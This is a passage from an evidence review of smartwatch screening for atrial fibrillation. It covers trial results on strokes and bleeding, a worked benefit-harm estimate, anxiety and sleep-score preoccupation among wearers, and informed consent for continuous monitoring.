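Smartwatches check the pulse only from time to time, so they miss short episodes of atrial fibrillation. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, discusses a trial of two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke. Sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch. Missing short episodes is a drawback for stroke patients, but it may be an accidental advantage for healthy wearers, because those episodes probably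 matter least.

Two trials published in 2023 tested whether anticoagulants help people whose pacemakers or similar implants have recorded short, silent episodes of AF. In ARTESiA, Healey and colleagues compared apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people. The rate of strokes and clots elsewhere in the body was 37% lower with apixaban (0.78% a year against 1.24%), but major bleeding was more common (1.53% a year against 1.12%). In NOAH-AFNET 6, Kirchhof and colleagues compared edoxaban with placebo in 2,536 people. They stopped the trial early after finding more bleeding and no clear benefit with edoxaban. The stroke rate was only about 1% a year in both groups.

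These rates are low for people in their late seventies, most of whom had other risk factors. Doctors estimate the stroke risk of someone with AF using the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which gives points for age, sex, high blood pressure, diabetes, earlier strokes and other heart or artery disease. They typically recommend an anticoagulant when the estimate reaches 2% a year, according to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*. But the score was developed in people whose AF was found in ordinary care, so it may overestimate stroke risk in people whose AF has been detected only by a device.

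### What EQUAL found

Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) reported the results of the EQUAL trial in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*. They enrolled 437 people aged 65 or over, with a median age of 75, from two Dutch hospital centres. All had a raised stroke risk, meaning a score of at least 2 for men or 3 for women. The researchers randomly assigned 219 to wear a watch for six months and 218 to standard care.

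People in the watch group were to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day, and to take a 30-second ECG if they had symptoms or received an irregular pulse alert. They sent in a median of 21 recordings each. Two specialist nurses reviewed every recording within 24 hours, discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist, and telephoned the patient if the cardiologist confirmed a problem.

Doctors found new AF in 21 people in the watch group (9.6%) and 5 in the control group (2.3%). The difference was 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7), so about 14 people had to wear a watch for each extra diagnosis, although the true number could be from 9 to 34. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) reports in *EQUAL* that 12 of the 21 people diagnosed in the watch group had no symptoms, whereas all 5 in the control group had symptoms.

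The watch clearly finds AF that standard care misses. The trial's design made this result almost certain, because it counted any confirmed episode of 30 seconds or more, and the watch group had many more chances to record one. Detection may have protected the 12 people without symptoms from an unsuspected danger, or they may never have come to any harm anyway. Detecting AF is a stand-in for the outcome that matters, which is whether people have fewer strokes.

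EQUAL was too small to show whether the watch prevented strokes. The watch group had one stroke and one death from heart disease, and the control group had two heart attacks. The watch led to about 16 extra diagnoses, all followed by treatment with anticoagulants. If those drugs worked as well as apixaban did in ARTESiA, they would have prevented about 0.04 strokes over six months. A trial would need many thousands of participants, followed for years, to detect an effect of that size.

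A foundation paid for the study, but Apple lent the watches and gave two of the researchers travel grants. Apple's support probably didn't affect the count of diagnoses much, but it may have affected how optimistically people described them. According to RTTNews' *Apple Watch Improves Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation, Study Finds*, Michiel Winter, the cardiologist who led the trial, suggested that fewer strokes would offset the cost of the watches, but EQUAL provides no evidence of fewer strokes.

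### Trials large enough to count strokes

Four larger trials used other monitors. All compared screening with usual care in older people.

| Trial | Participants | Monitoring | AF diagnosed | Strokes | Serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP (Sweden) | About 28,000 aged 75 or 76 | Handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks | New AF in about 3% of those screened | No clear difference | No clear difference |
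| LOOP (Denmark) | 6,004 aged 70 to 90 | Implant recording continuously for years | 31.8% against 12.2% | 4.5% against 5.6% | 4.3% against 3.5% |
| GUARD-AF (US) | 11,905 aged 70 or over | Patch for two weeks | 5.0% against 3.3% | 0.7% against 0.6% | 1.0% against 1.1% |
| AMALFI (UK) | 5,040 aged 65 or over | Patch for two weeks | 6.8% against 5.4% | 2.7% against 2.5% | Not a main outcome |

LOOP (Svendsen and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2021) gives the clearest picture of overdiagnosis. The researchers implanted a small recorder under the skin of a quarter of the participants and followed everyone for just over five years. Per 1,000 people, the implant led to 196 extra diagnoses. It was associated with 11 fewer people having a stroke or a clot elsewhere and 8 more having a major bleed, but chance could explain both differences. The stroke and clot result is compatible with anything from about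 22 fewer people per 1,000 to 3 more.

Even at the favourable end of that range, most of the 196 extra people with a diagnosis would not have had a stroke during the trial. After five years, the unscreened group still had fewer diagnoses, so a large share of the AF found by screening would probably have stayed undetected for a long time. Screening in LOOP may therefore have caused substantial overdiagnosis and still prevented some strokes.

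STROKESTOP had the most encouraging result. Svennberg and colleagues randomly chose which residents of two Swedish regions to invite for screening, and only about half of those invited took part. After a median of 6.9 years, 31.9% of those invited had had a stroke, clot or serious bleed, or had died, compared with 33.0% of those not invited (hazard ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.00). Counting harms and benefits together is sensible because preventing a stroke is worth less if the drug causes a haemorrhage. But deaths made up most of the total, the difference was only just statistically significant, and none of the separate outcomes differed clearly.

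GUARD-AF might have shown whether screening for AF prevents strokes, but the COVID-19 pandemic ended recruitment before the trial reached its target of about 52,000 people, and researchers followed participants for a median of only 15 months. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) reported that screening found more AF without preventing strokes, and that the early ending left the question open. The researchers advised against routine screening until it is clear whom to screen, how and for how long.

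The most recent of the four, AMALFI, shows how the advantage of screening can shrink with time. Wijesurendra and colleagues posted patches to people identified as at raised risk by an automated search of health records at 27 general practices. Their mean age was 78, and 19% had already had a stroke or a brief warning stroke, according to ACC's *AMALFI* (2025). After two and a half years, the proportion of people diagnosed with AF was only 1.4 percentage points higher in the screened group. Screening added an average of about half a month of anticoagulant treatment per person, far too little to noticeably affect the number of strokes.

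ESC (2025) gives two reasons why the screening may have had so little effect. Half of the AF that the patches detected was "low-burden", meaning the heart was in AF only a small part of the time. Doctors also found more AF without the patches than the researchers had expected. The second reason probably applies even more strongly to watch owners who have regular check-ups.

### Strokes and bleeds per 1,000 people screened

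A worked example helps to show what these results could mean for screening with a watch. Take 1,000 people like those in EQUAL, and assume that:

- the watch finds 73 extra cases of AF, as in EQUAL;
- all 73 people take an anticoagulant for five years, and none of them would otherwise have had a diagnosis in that time;
- 1.24% of them a year would have a stroke without it, and it prevents 37% of those strokes, as in ARTESiA;
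- it causes 0.41 extra major bleeds per 100 people a year, also as in ARTESiA.

Without treatment, these 73 people would have 4 or 5 strokes in five years. The drug would prevent 1.7 of them and cause 1.5 major bleeds. About 71 of the 73 would take a tablet for five years without avoiding a stroke. Screening 14 people with a watch is enough for one extra diagnosis, but preventing one stroke would require screening about 600.

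In symbols, if the watch finds *n* extra cases and treatment lasts *t* years, the drug prevents *n* × *t* × *s* × *r* strokes and causes *n* × *t* × *b* bleeds. Here *s* is the yearly risk of stroke without treatment, *r* is the share of strokes the drug prevents and *b* is the yearly risk of an extra bleed. The number of cases and the length of treatment appear on both sides, so they cancel out when the two are compared:

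strokes prevented ÷ bleeds caused = (s × r) ÷ b

A better watch that found twice as many cases with the same stroke risk would double the benefit and the harm, and leave the balance where it was. If the additional cases were briefer and less risky, the balance would get worse. The yearly stroke risk of the AF that the watch finds is therefore the assumption that matters most, and also the one that researchers know least about for watches:

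| Yearly stroke risk without treatment | Strokes prevented | Major bleeds caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.24% (ARTESiA) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 4.1 | 1.5 |

At a yearly stroke risk of about 1.1%, treatment prevents as many strokes as it causes bleeds. That is close to the stroke rates in the two drug trials, and the bleeding figure is uncertain too. ARTESiA's bleeding difference of 0.41 covers everyone assigned to each drug, including those who stopped taking it. Among people who kept taking it, the difference was 0.77, which would mean 2.8 bleeds in the example and a break-even stroke risk of 2.1%. ARTESiA also compared the drug with aspirin, which causes some bleeding itself, so the difference from no treatment could be larger.

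But a stroke is usually worse than a major bleed, because it often leaves permanent disability, while many bleeds on these drugs are in the gut, where doctors can treat them. In ARTESiA, 5 people taking apixaban and 8 taking aspirin died of bleeding, so the extra bleeds did not lead to extra deaths from bleeding. If one stroke counts as much as two bleeds, the break-even risk falls to between about 0.6% and 1%, and treatment does slightly more good than harm for people like those in ARTESiA.

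On these figures, treating AF found by a watch probably does a little more good than harm for people in their seventies with several risk factors. Treatment would be hard to justify for Graham, who scores zero on CHA₂DS₂-VASc. His cardiologist would normally advise against an anticoagulant, so he would have a diagnosis but no treatment.

### Heartline and SAFER

Heartline is the obvious trial to consult for an answer because it tests the Apple Watch itself. Johnson & Johnson runs it with Apple, and both have a commercial interest in the result, since Apple sells the watch and Johnson & Johnson sells the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in the United States.

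Researchers enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over between February 2020 and December 2022 (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026, *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial*). They randomly assigned three-quarters to a group with a watch and the rest to a control group without one, according to *The Heartline Experience*. Participants used an app that collected their reports and encouraged those who got an alert to see a doctor. The trial therefore tests a watch together with organised support that most owners do not have.

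TCTMD expected the results at the ACC's annual meeting in March 2026. The paper by Hills and colleagues came out in April, but covers recruitment and has no figures on strokes or bleeding. The recruitment figures give reason to doubt that any result would apply widely. Of the participants who gave their details, 93.0% were White, 2.7% Black and 2.5% Hispanic. Only 11% of the app's 321,272 installations led to enrolment, so participants were probably unusually willing to use a health app.

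Even a trial of this size may be too small to detect a realistic benefit. If 15 in every 1,000 participants had a stroke, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 3 per 1,000, which is larger than the benefit of 1.7 per 1,000 over five years predicted in the worked example. A finding of "no significant difference" from Heartline would therefore be compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. A large reduction in strokes, however, would suggest that AF found by a watch is more dangerous than ARTESiA implies.

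The British SAFER trial is testing whether screening people aged 70 and over with a handheld ECG prevents strokes, and its follow-up should end in 2027. The EQUAL researchers expect it to help show whether treating AF found by screening reduces strokes, heart failure or cognitive decline. Its results will be less informative about younger watch owners, and no trial of this kind has included enough of them to be useful.

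### An opportunity for prevention, or treatment without shown benefit

EBSCO's case for early detection is that when earlier treatment "meaningfully reduces risk, early detection isn’t overdiagnosis". Waiting for symptoms makes little sense on this view, because the first symptom may be a stroke that leaves the person unable to speak. Anticoagulants work well in people with ordinary AF, and ARTESiA suggests they also prevent some strokes when AF is brief and silent. T. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist on Heartline's executive committee, told TCTMD that wearables are "extremely valuable" for diagnosing AF in people over 65 with other risk factors.

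Defenders of screening can also point to evidence that the AF it finds is a sign of a less healthy heart. ESC (2026) reported that heart failure is common in people with AF found by screening, and that their risk is similar to that of people who already knew they had AF. It concluded that such AF is "not a benign condition". This is a good reason to take the finding seriously and to check for heart failure. It is weaker support for anticoagulants, which prevent clots but do not treat heart failure.

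Sceptics reply that EBSCO's statement assumes what needs to be proved, that earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. The screening trials set out to test this, and only STROKESTOP had a positive main result, by a narrow margin. ACC's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) calls the effect on strokes and deaths inconsistent and warns of a significant increase in bleeding. To sceptics, using watches to send millions of people towards a drug on this evidence puts treatment ahead of proof, as Wilson and Jungner feared.

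The sceptics are right about the evidence, but they can overstate what follows from it. None of the trials rules out a worthwhile benefit, and a confidence interval that runs from 22 fewer strokes per 1,000 to 3 more is poor evidence that screening is useless. The two sides also tend to have different patients in mind. A watch can send the same alert to a 72-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, for whom the argument for prevention is plausible, and to Graham, for whom the argument against treatment is strong.

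The ACC article suggests concentrating on people aged 65 to 74, who may get the best balance between preventing strokes and causing bleeds. That seems reasonable, because bleeding becomes more common with age. But everyone in STROKESTOP was 75 or 76, so the trial did not test screening in the suggested age group. The best age for screening is still largely a matter of judgement.

Winter's hope that the watches would pay for themselves looks optimistic on these figures. If preventing one stroke takes about 600 watches at, say, $300 each, the watches alone cost $180,000, and nurses, drugs and the treatment of bleeds add to that. The cost is much lower if people already own a watch, but then the health service cannot control who gets screened.

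### Why one success story cannot settle the matter

Stories about individuals are often more persuasive than any of these trials. In an invented example that follows a common pattern, a doctor who owns a company selling AI analysis of wearable data publishes the case of a 68-year-old customer. The software detects that her resting heart rate has gradually fallen over two months. A blood test shows slightly raised thyroid-stimulating hormone, a sign that her thyroid may be underactive. She takes thyroid hormone tablets, her blood test returns to normal and she feels less tired.

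The AI may have done her no good even if every fact in the story is true. Mild thyroid changes often improve without treatment. People also tend to have tests when they feel worse than usual, so many would feel better later anyway. The TRUST trial (Stott and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2017) gave either thyroid hormone or a placebo to 737 people aged 65 or over with a mildly underactive thyroid. After a year, the hormone had improved their blood tests but not their symptoms or tiredness. Blood test results also moved towards normal in the placebo group, from an average of about 6.4 to 5.5 units. A doctor who had given the tablets to a single patient would have credited them with her improvement, though some of it could have happened without them.

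The story also leaves out the other customers. Suppose 100,000 people use the software and 1% of them have an undiagnosed thyroid problem. Even if the software is worthless and flags 5% of users at random, it will flag 50 people with the problem. The company could publish 50 true accounts of early detection without mentioning the 4,950 people the software flagged for nothing or the 950 whose problem it missed.

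Even if the doctor's account is true, her financial interest gives her a reason to publish this case instead of one in which a customer had three scans and a biopsy for a harmless lump. Readers can't know how many of those there were. A case report can show that the software can flag a thyroid change, which is worth knowing if nobody has seen it happen before, but only a randomised trial of the alerts could show whether customers are better off with them.

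## Anxiety, reassurance and constant self-checking

Graham took five ECGs on the evening of his alert, although the first was normal. Many people would probably do the same, but for a few wearers, checking becomes a habit that makes their worry worse.

### How checking can feed itself

The proposed loop begins with a reading that the wearer can't interpret, such as an ECG that the watch labels inconclusive. The uncertainty worries them, so they take another. Each new recording may also be unclear, which starts the loop again. Worry can also raise the heart rate and make people notice chest flutters they would otherwise have ignored.

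The more often someone checks, the more likely they are to get an unclear result. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, 20 patients took 3,604 watch ECGs in a year, and 185 of them (5%) were inconclusive. If every recording had the same independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one inconclusive result would be 23% for someone who took five in an evening and 92% for someone who took fifty. The median patient's rate was only 2.4%, so some patients got far more unclear results than others.

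Much then depends on how the wearer responds. Suppose 5% of recordings are unclear, and each unclear one prompts *k* more. One planned recording then leads, on average, to a total of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.05k)

Someone who takes four more ECGs after each unclear one ends up with 1.25 recordings for every one they planned. If they take ten more each time, they end up with twice as many as planned. With twenty, the formula gives no finite total, so the checking has no natural end. The model is crude, but it shows how the same watch could leave most owners untroubled while a few are unable to stop checking.

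Normal results may also keep people checking. A watch ECG covers about 30 seconds, so the relief may not last. In the interviews reported in *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients felt safe after a normal result and could become anxious after an abnormal one. Some were also unsure which symptoms justified a recording, which probably makes it harder to know when to stop checking.

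Lindsey Rosman, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who works with heart patients, published an extreme case. According to Digital Trends, a 70-year-old woman with AF took 916 ECGs on her watch in one year, made 12 visits to clinics and emergency departments, and repeatedly called her clinicians. The patients in the ablation study averaged 180 recordings a year, and the most active took 453. One case can't show how common such frequent checking is, or whether she would have worried as much without a watch.

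Anxiety about monitoring data can also affect people with no known illness. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man who came to an emergency department in a panic, with pain in the left side of his chest. He had read too much into his watch ECGs, which were unremarkable.

### When a sleep score becomes a target

The loop may be even harder to escape with sleep, because trying to sleep can keep people awake. In *Orthosomnia*, Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) used the title word to mean a preoccupation with perfect sleep. They had noticed that more patients were seeking treatment for self-diagnosed sleep problems after their trackers showed periods of light or restless sleep.

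In *Orthosomnia*, Pham (2026) uses an existing model of insomnia to explain how sleep scores can worsen sleep. A person who gets a poor score watches their sleep more closely, becomes more determined to sleep well and tries harder to do so, perhaps by spending longer in bed. All of this makes them more alert when they need to be less so, and the next score may be worse. Someone who wakes up rested can also get a poor score, and they can't find out why because companies don't generally disclose how they calculate it.

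Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend heavily on the definition. In *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 523 adults, 81% of them women, with a median age of 21. They counted people as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia but not severe general anxiety, and scored highly on a questionnaire about sleep worries, scored from 10 to 50. The prevalence was 3.0% with a cut-off of 40 and 14.0% with a cut-off of 30. The higher figure deserves little weight, because 30 was the median score among people who didn't use a tracker.

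Tracker users worried more about sleep, with a median score of 35. But only tracker users could count as cases, so the survey can't show whether people without trackers have the same problem.

*Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 994 British adults, preoccupation with sleep that interfered with daily life correlated with rigid sleep habits (0.60). Both correlated less strongly with sleep tracking (0.33 and 0.36). In a second sample of 473 people, those with higher orthosomnia scores also tended to have more health anxiety, perfectionism and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Pham therefore suggests that orthosomnia, which is not an established disorder, may arise from these vulnerabilities. The suggested treatment is to monitor less, for example by not looking at sleep scores for a while.

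### People who already have a diagnosis

The study that journalists cite most often for the claim that watches cause anxiety, *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), is about people who already had atrial fibrillation. Rosman, Lampert and colleagues surveyed 172 patients of a heart-rhythm clinic in North Carolina, 83 of whom had used a wearable, and linked their answers to nine months of medical records.

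| Average per patient | Wearable users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom monitoring and preoccupation (0 to 4) | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Treatment concerns (a lower score means more concern) | 77.7 | 84.1 |
| AF-related visits, tests and procedures | 4.05 | 2.70 |
| Messages to clinicians | 3.59 | 2.41 |

News accounts differ on whether wearable users with atrial fibrillation were more anxious overall. AJMC's *Wearable Devices Heighten Symptom Monitoring, Health Care Visits for Atrial Fibrillation* reports "higher anxiety levels", and a press release from UNC School of Medicine describes wearables as amplifying anxiety. But total scores on the Cardiac Anxiety Questionnaire did not differ between the groups, according to Healio's *In patients with AF, those with wearables use health care resources more* (2024).

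Both can seem true because the questionnaire has three parts. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* lists them as fear about the heart, attention to it, and avoidance of activities such as exercise. Wearable users scored about a fifth of a point higher on attention, on a scale from 0 to 4. One of the statements that people rate is "I pay attention to my heart beat". Anyone who wears a watch to follow their heart rhythm would probably agree with that, whether or not they are afraid.

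More worryingly, one in five users reported intense fear and anxiety after an irregular rhythm notification, and about one in five always contacted their doctor after one. The paper's abstract combines these findings, but they came from separate questions, so the two groups may not have been the same people. Each group had only about 17 people. However, 64% of users said their device made them feel safe.

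The extra care is hard to interpret. Users had 1.35 more AF-related visits, tests and procedures than non-users, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.02 to 2.68). Only 24% of invited patients completed the survey. The researchers matched users with non-users on age, sex, type of AF, socioeconomic status, stroke risk and earlier treatment, but apparently not on anxiety before buying a device. In an editorial quoted by Healio, two Toronto heart specialists asked whether the users would have sought more care even without a device.

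Random assignment deals with that problem. In *Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches*, Paul, Tran and colleagues (2023) used data from Pulsewatch, a trial of a smartwatch that checks for atrial fibrillation. They compared 54 stroke survivors assigned to use the watch for 30 days with 56 assigned to no monitoring. Anxiety showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, and they concluded that prescribing the watches "does not adversely affect" it.

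That conclusion is too strong. The odds of at least mild anxiety were 1.90 times as high with the watch (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 4.32). If 28% of people without a watch were anxious, as in the control group at the start, about 42% of people with one would be, with an interval from 25% to 63%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a slight reduction in anxiety to a large increase. Most participants had also worn the watch for two weeks in an earlier phase, so the trial mainly compared continuing to wear it with stopping.

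Only six of the people using the watch received an alert, so the trial provided little evidence about the alerts themselves. Mensah Otabil, Dai and colleagues (2023) report in *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* that another analysis of Pulsewatch found alerts were unlikely to cause significant anxiety in older people but might make them think their health was worse.

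Patients' own accounts help explain why many like monitoring anyway. Rush, Seaton and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, held focus groups with 30 Canadian patients, whose average age was 73. Some used their readings to learn what was normal for them, or to decide whether to wait or seek help. One called the smartwatch a game changer. Others limited their use of technology so daily life could feel normal.

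In *Patient Perspectives on the "Future Patient" Telerehabilitation Program for Atrial Fibrillation*, a patient who had found a home ECG monitor very reassuring said, "I missed it when they took it away from me." The remark could mean that the monitor was useful, or the patient had come to depend on it to feel safe.

### What this means for healthy buyers

Patients with AF know what an irregular reading probably means and may have a clinic to send it to. Graham had neither advantage. But these patients also have a real illness to worry about, and according to UNC Health's *Heart Condition?*, some heart-rate alerts may become less useful after a diagnosis. Their results could therefore overstate or understate the effect on healthy people.

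MIPACT, a Michigan study, included only people with no history of atrial fibrillation or stroke in its analysis of alerts. Pastapur and colleagues questioned 76 people who had reported an irregular heartbeat notification and found that 32 (42%) were anxious about it, 26 mildly and 6 moderately. The average anxiety score was 4.27 out of 21, just below the usual threshold for mild anxiety.

The 42% is probably higher than the rate among everyone who gets such a notification, because people who weren't bothered by theirs may not have contacted the researchers. Most of the notifications came from a blood pressure cuff, and a watch that interrupts someone at work could be more or less alarming than a cuff. Nobody had measured the same people's anxiety beforehand, and the researchers didn't check whether it faded after normal ECGs.

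Rhythm alerts also reach very few people. In the Apple Heart Study, about 1 participant in 200 received one over roughly four months. A sleep or readiness score can arrive every morning, so these scores could cause more worry in total even if each one causes much less.

The evidence about scores is thin. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a nationally representative Canadian survey, found that anxious people slept less, and that the link was stronger among wearable users. That difference in strength explained only 1.2% of the variation in sleep, and the slopes printed in the paper are steeper for non-users, which contradicts the text. The experiment with falsely low step counts is better evidence that a number can do harm.

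Recent studies don't settle how rhythm alerts affect anxiety in healthy buyers. In the 2025 paper *Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals from smartwatch improves mindfulness*, adding watch readings to a training course was associated with less stress but no improvement in anxiety. EQUAL recruited older people at high risk of stroke, and the 2026 trial of watch ECGs after ablation recruited people with known AF. To answer the question for people like Graham, a randomised trial of rhythm alerts in healthy buyers would have to measure anxiety beforehand, soon after any alert and a year later.

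### Why anxious people may choose to monitor

Without such a trial, researchers have to compare people who chose a device with people who didn't. Someone who worries about their heart has an obvious reason to buy a watch that checks it. In Rush and colleagues' focus groups, several people had bought their devices because of AF, and one did so straight after a friend's watch detected it.

If anxious people are more likely to buy a watch, it can look harmful even when it makes nobody anxious. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are prone to health anxiety, and that 60% of them buy a watch, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 120 of the 360 owners (33%) are anxious, compared with 80 of the 640 non-owners (12.5%), so owners are more than two and a half times as likely to be anxious.

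The opposite bias is also possible, because people who find monitoring upsetting may stop, and a survey of current users would miss them. Rosman and colleagues partly avoided this by counting anyone who had ever used a wearable.

Anxious people may also respond differently to the same device, so an average could hide harm to some wearers and relief for others. TechTarget's *Wearables linked to 'pathologic' heart disease symptom monitoring* quotes Rosman and colleagues, who thought that many people with AF may benefit from wearables, while "a considerable proportion" may suffer adverse effects.

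### Feeling responsible for one's own readings

Monitoring may also change what people expect of themselves. Nobody could have blamed Graham for not knowing his heart rhythm before he bought the watch, but once he has a record of it, ignoring that record becomes a choice. If he turned off the alerts and later had a stroke, he might blame himself, and other people might blame him too.

Pham suggests that the "perceived obligation to act" on a measurement may be more stressful than the measurement itself. People can also feel guilty about not monitoring enough. One of Rush and colleagues' participants, whose clinicians had recommended several devices, admitted to being "pretty slack" about using them and talked about having to learn not to begrudge it.

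Defenders of monitoring reply that it gives people control over something that used to happen to them without warning. In *Wearable Technologies and Stress*, Canali, De Marchi and Aliverti (2023) similarly argue that devices that estimate stress can increase autonomy by giving more people knowledge of their own stress, but they also warn that this knowledge could itself be stressful.

The reply is convincing when the wearer can do something useful about a reading. A patient with AF whose doctor has asked for a recording whenever symptoms appear knows what to do and who will look at the recording. The reply is much weaker for a sleep score, since trying harder to sleep may make sleep worse, and a poor score may be due to night shifts or a new baby. It is weaker still for Graham, who may feel he has to watch for AF even though his cardiologist would normally advise against treating it.

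Wearers would probably find monitoring less burdensome if they knew when they had done enough. A fixed number of ECGs, as in the Michigan procedure, would at least give them a stopping point.

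## What users consent to

When Graham set up his watch, he accepted several health features in a row, including the one that checked his pulse for AF. That was his only chance to refuse the screening before it began. The extra ECGs, the patch and the yearly scan all followed from that choice, so it matters whether he had enough information when he made it.

### Five conditions and a typical set-up

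Medical ethicists usually count consent as informed only if it meets five conditions. The person must receive the relevant information (disclosure), understand it, be free of undue pressure (voluntariness), be mentally able to decide (capacity), and make a decision.

Disclosure is the weakest part of consent in a typical set-up. According to Predel and Steger, users need to know what false positives and missed cases can lead to, which tests may follow an alert, and that those tests may reveal something unrelated. In 2021 they found that Apple gave only a brief introduction to AF and the watch's ECG. Graham would have learned from it what the feature was meant to detect, but not that using it could lead to a yearly scan of his aorta.

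People may not understand what a company does disclose, because they rarely read it. Sui, Sui and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of consumer wearables in health research*, cite an estimate that 97% of people accepted in 51 seconds a privacy policy that should have taken about 30 minutes to read. People probably read a short screen about their heart more carefully, but the company can't tell whether they have understood it. A doctor can ask a patient to explain the test in their own words, and the patient can ask questions.

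Users can choose a heart-rhythm feature more freely than they can accept the privacy policy. Graham could have left the feature off and still used the watch for running. But refusing the general terms often means not using the device at all, as Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*. Pressure from an employer or insurer can also make a choice less free.

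Most adult buyers have the capacity to decide, though a set-up screen can't check this. Whether they make a real decision is less clear. Graham tapped a button to accept the feature, but he did so because it was the quickest way to get to the running app.

The more a result can change a person's life, the more they should know before they turn the feature on. A heart rhythm alert can give someone a possible diagnosis they never asked about, whereas people step on bathroom scales to learn their weight. A defender of the companies could point out that nobody signs a consent form for scales, which is a fair objection to demanding hospital procedures for every sleep score.

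Predel and Steger want users to talk with a doctor, which would be better for each user but is hardly feasible for all of them. Ten-minute conversations with the 419,297 people in the Apple Heart Study would have taken about 70,000 hours, or 32 hours for every person who later got an alert. Clear written information is the only realistic option for most buyers, and doctors could concentrate on people whose age or health makes the decision harder.

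### What people invited to screening are told

In England, women invited for breast screening receive a leaflet to help them decide. The version the NHS introduced in 2013 said that about 4 in 100 women are called back for more tests and that 1 of those 4 has cancer. It also said that for every woman whose life screening saves, about three are overdiagnosed, meaning they are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening.

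A watch owner gets much less information. Apple's set-up reminder that the watch can miss hypertension is useful, but Apple doesn't tell a 25-year-old that an alert is about as likely to be wrong as right. Overdiagnosis is probably the hardest idea to grasp without help, because most people assume that finding a disease early must be good for them.

A company could write a similar summary for AF. For people like those in the EQUAL trial, who were in their seventies and at raised risk of stroke, it might read: "If 1,000 people like you wear this watch, about 73 will learn that they have AF, which they would not otherwise have known. If all 73 take a blood thinner for five years, it may prevent about two strokes and cause one or two major bleeds." These figures come from the earlier worked example and depend on its assumptions, so the company would also have to say that no trial has confirmed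 them.

People given a good leaflet may still make a poor decision. Predel and Steger note that people often make poorly informed decisions in other screening programmes too. But a woman invited for screening at least has the figures in writing and a clinic she can ring.

### Why one agreement at the start is not enough

Consent to an ordinary test covers one test, on one day, for a known purpose. A watch keeps measuring for years, and its software changes during that time. Apple released its hypertension feature as a software update in 2025, so a watch bought in 2023 could start checking its owner for a condition it didn't check for when it was bought.

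Existing features can also change. The FDA-approved plan allows Apple to revise the hypertension feature without a new application, and revisions could shift the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Someone who accepted the feature because it rarely gave false alarms might not have accepted a more sensitive version.

Companies can also learn new things about users from old data. Watches recorded the pulse optically for years before companies used the signal to look for high blood pressure. A company that keeps such recordings could run a new detector on data from three years ago and find signs of a condition it could not have asked the wearer's permission to look for at the time.

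Even if the software never changed, people could not foresee what it would record. A clinician interviewed for *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology* said of patients that "you don't yet know what you're consenting to have sort of recorded". One caregiver was uneasy that a device might detect her emotions after an argument with her husband. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a 2026 review, also notes that people whose voices are recorded continuously can't know in advance which events they will want to keep private.

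*Recommendations for the Quality Management of Patient-Generated Health Data* found no well-established way to obtain consent for continuous data collection. It reports that patients in remote-monitoring programmes for diabetes, heart-rhythm and sleep disorders sign one consent form at the beginning.

### Planning for unexpected findings

The most detailed official advice on unexpected findings is in *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which advised President Obama. It covers DNA sequencing, tests on samples such as blood, and imaging, in hospitals, research and direct sales to consumers.

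The commission divided incidental findings into those that experts know a test can produce, which it called anticipatable, and those that nobody could have expected. It used the term *secondary finding* for something a tester deliberately looks for that is not the main purpose of the test. Graham's widened aorta is an anticipatable incidental finding, since cardiologists know that a heart scan can reveal one. His alert is closer to a secondary finding, because the company deliberately looked for AF in his pulse, although he wanted the device for running.

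The commission advises telling people about both kinds of findings before the test. Testers should describe the likely incidental findings, thoroughly describe any secondary findings they will look for, and explain which results they will and won't pass on. When a finding turns up, companies could explain it, advise the customer on how to get care, or refer them to a clinician.

The commission wanted companies to give consumers this information when they were deciding whether to buy, but a watch's set-up screen appears after the customer has paid. The commission also wanted companies to state what they would not report. For a watch, that would include heart attacks, which its ECG can't recognise.

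The commission left industry to develop most of the details and asked governments to restrict sales only as needed to prevent serious harm. It also assumed a test with a beginning and an end, so it gave little guidance on when to ask for consent again.

### The right not to know

The *right not to know* is a person's claim to decline information about their own health. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine gives this claim some legal standing by requiring states that join it to respect a person's wish not to be informed.

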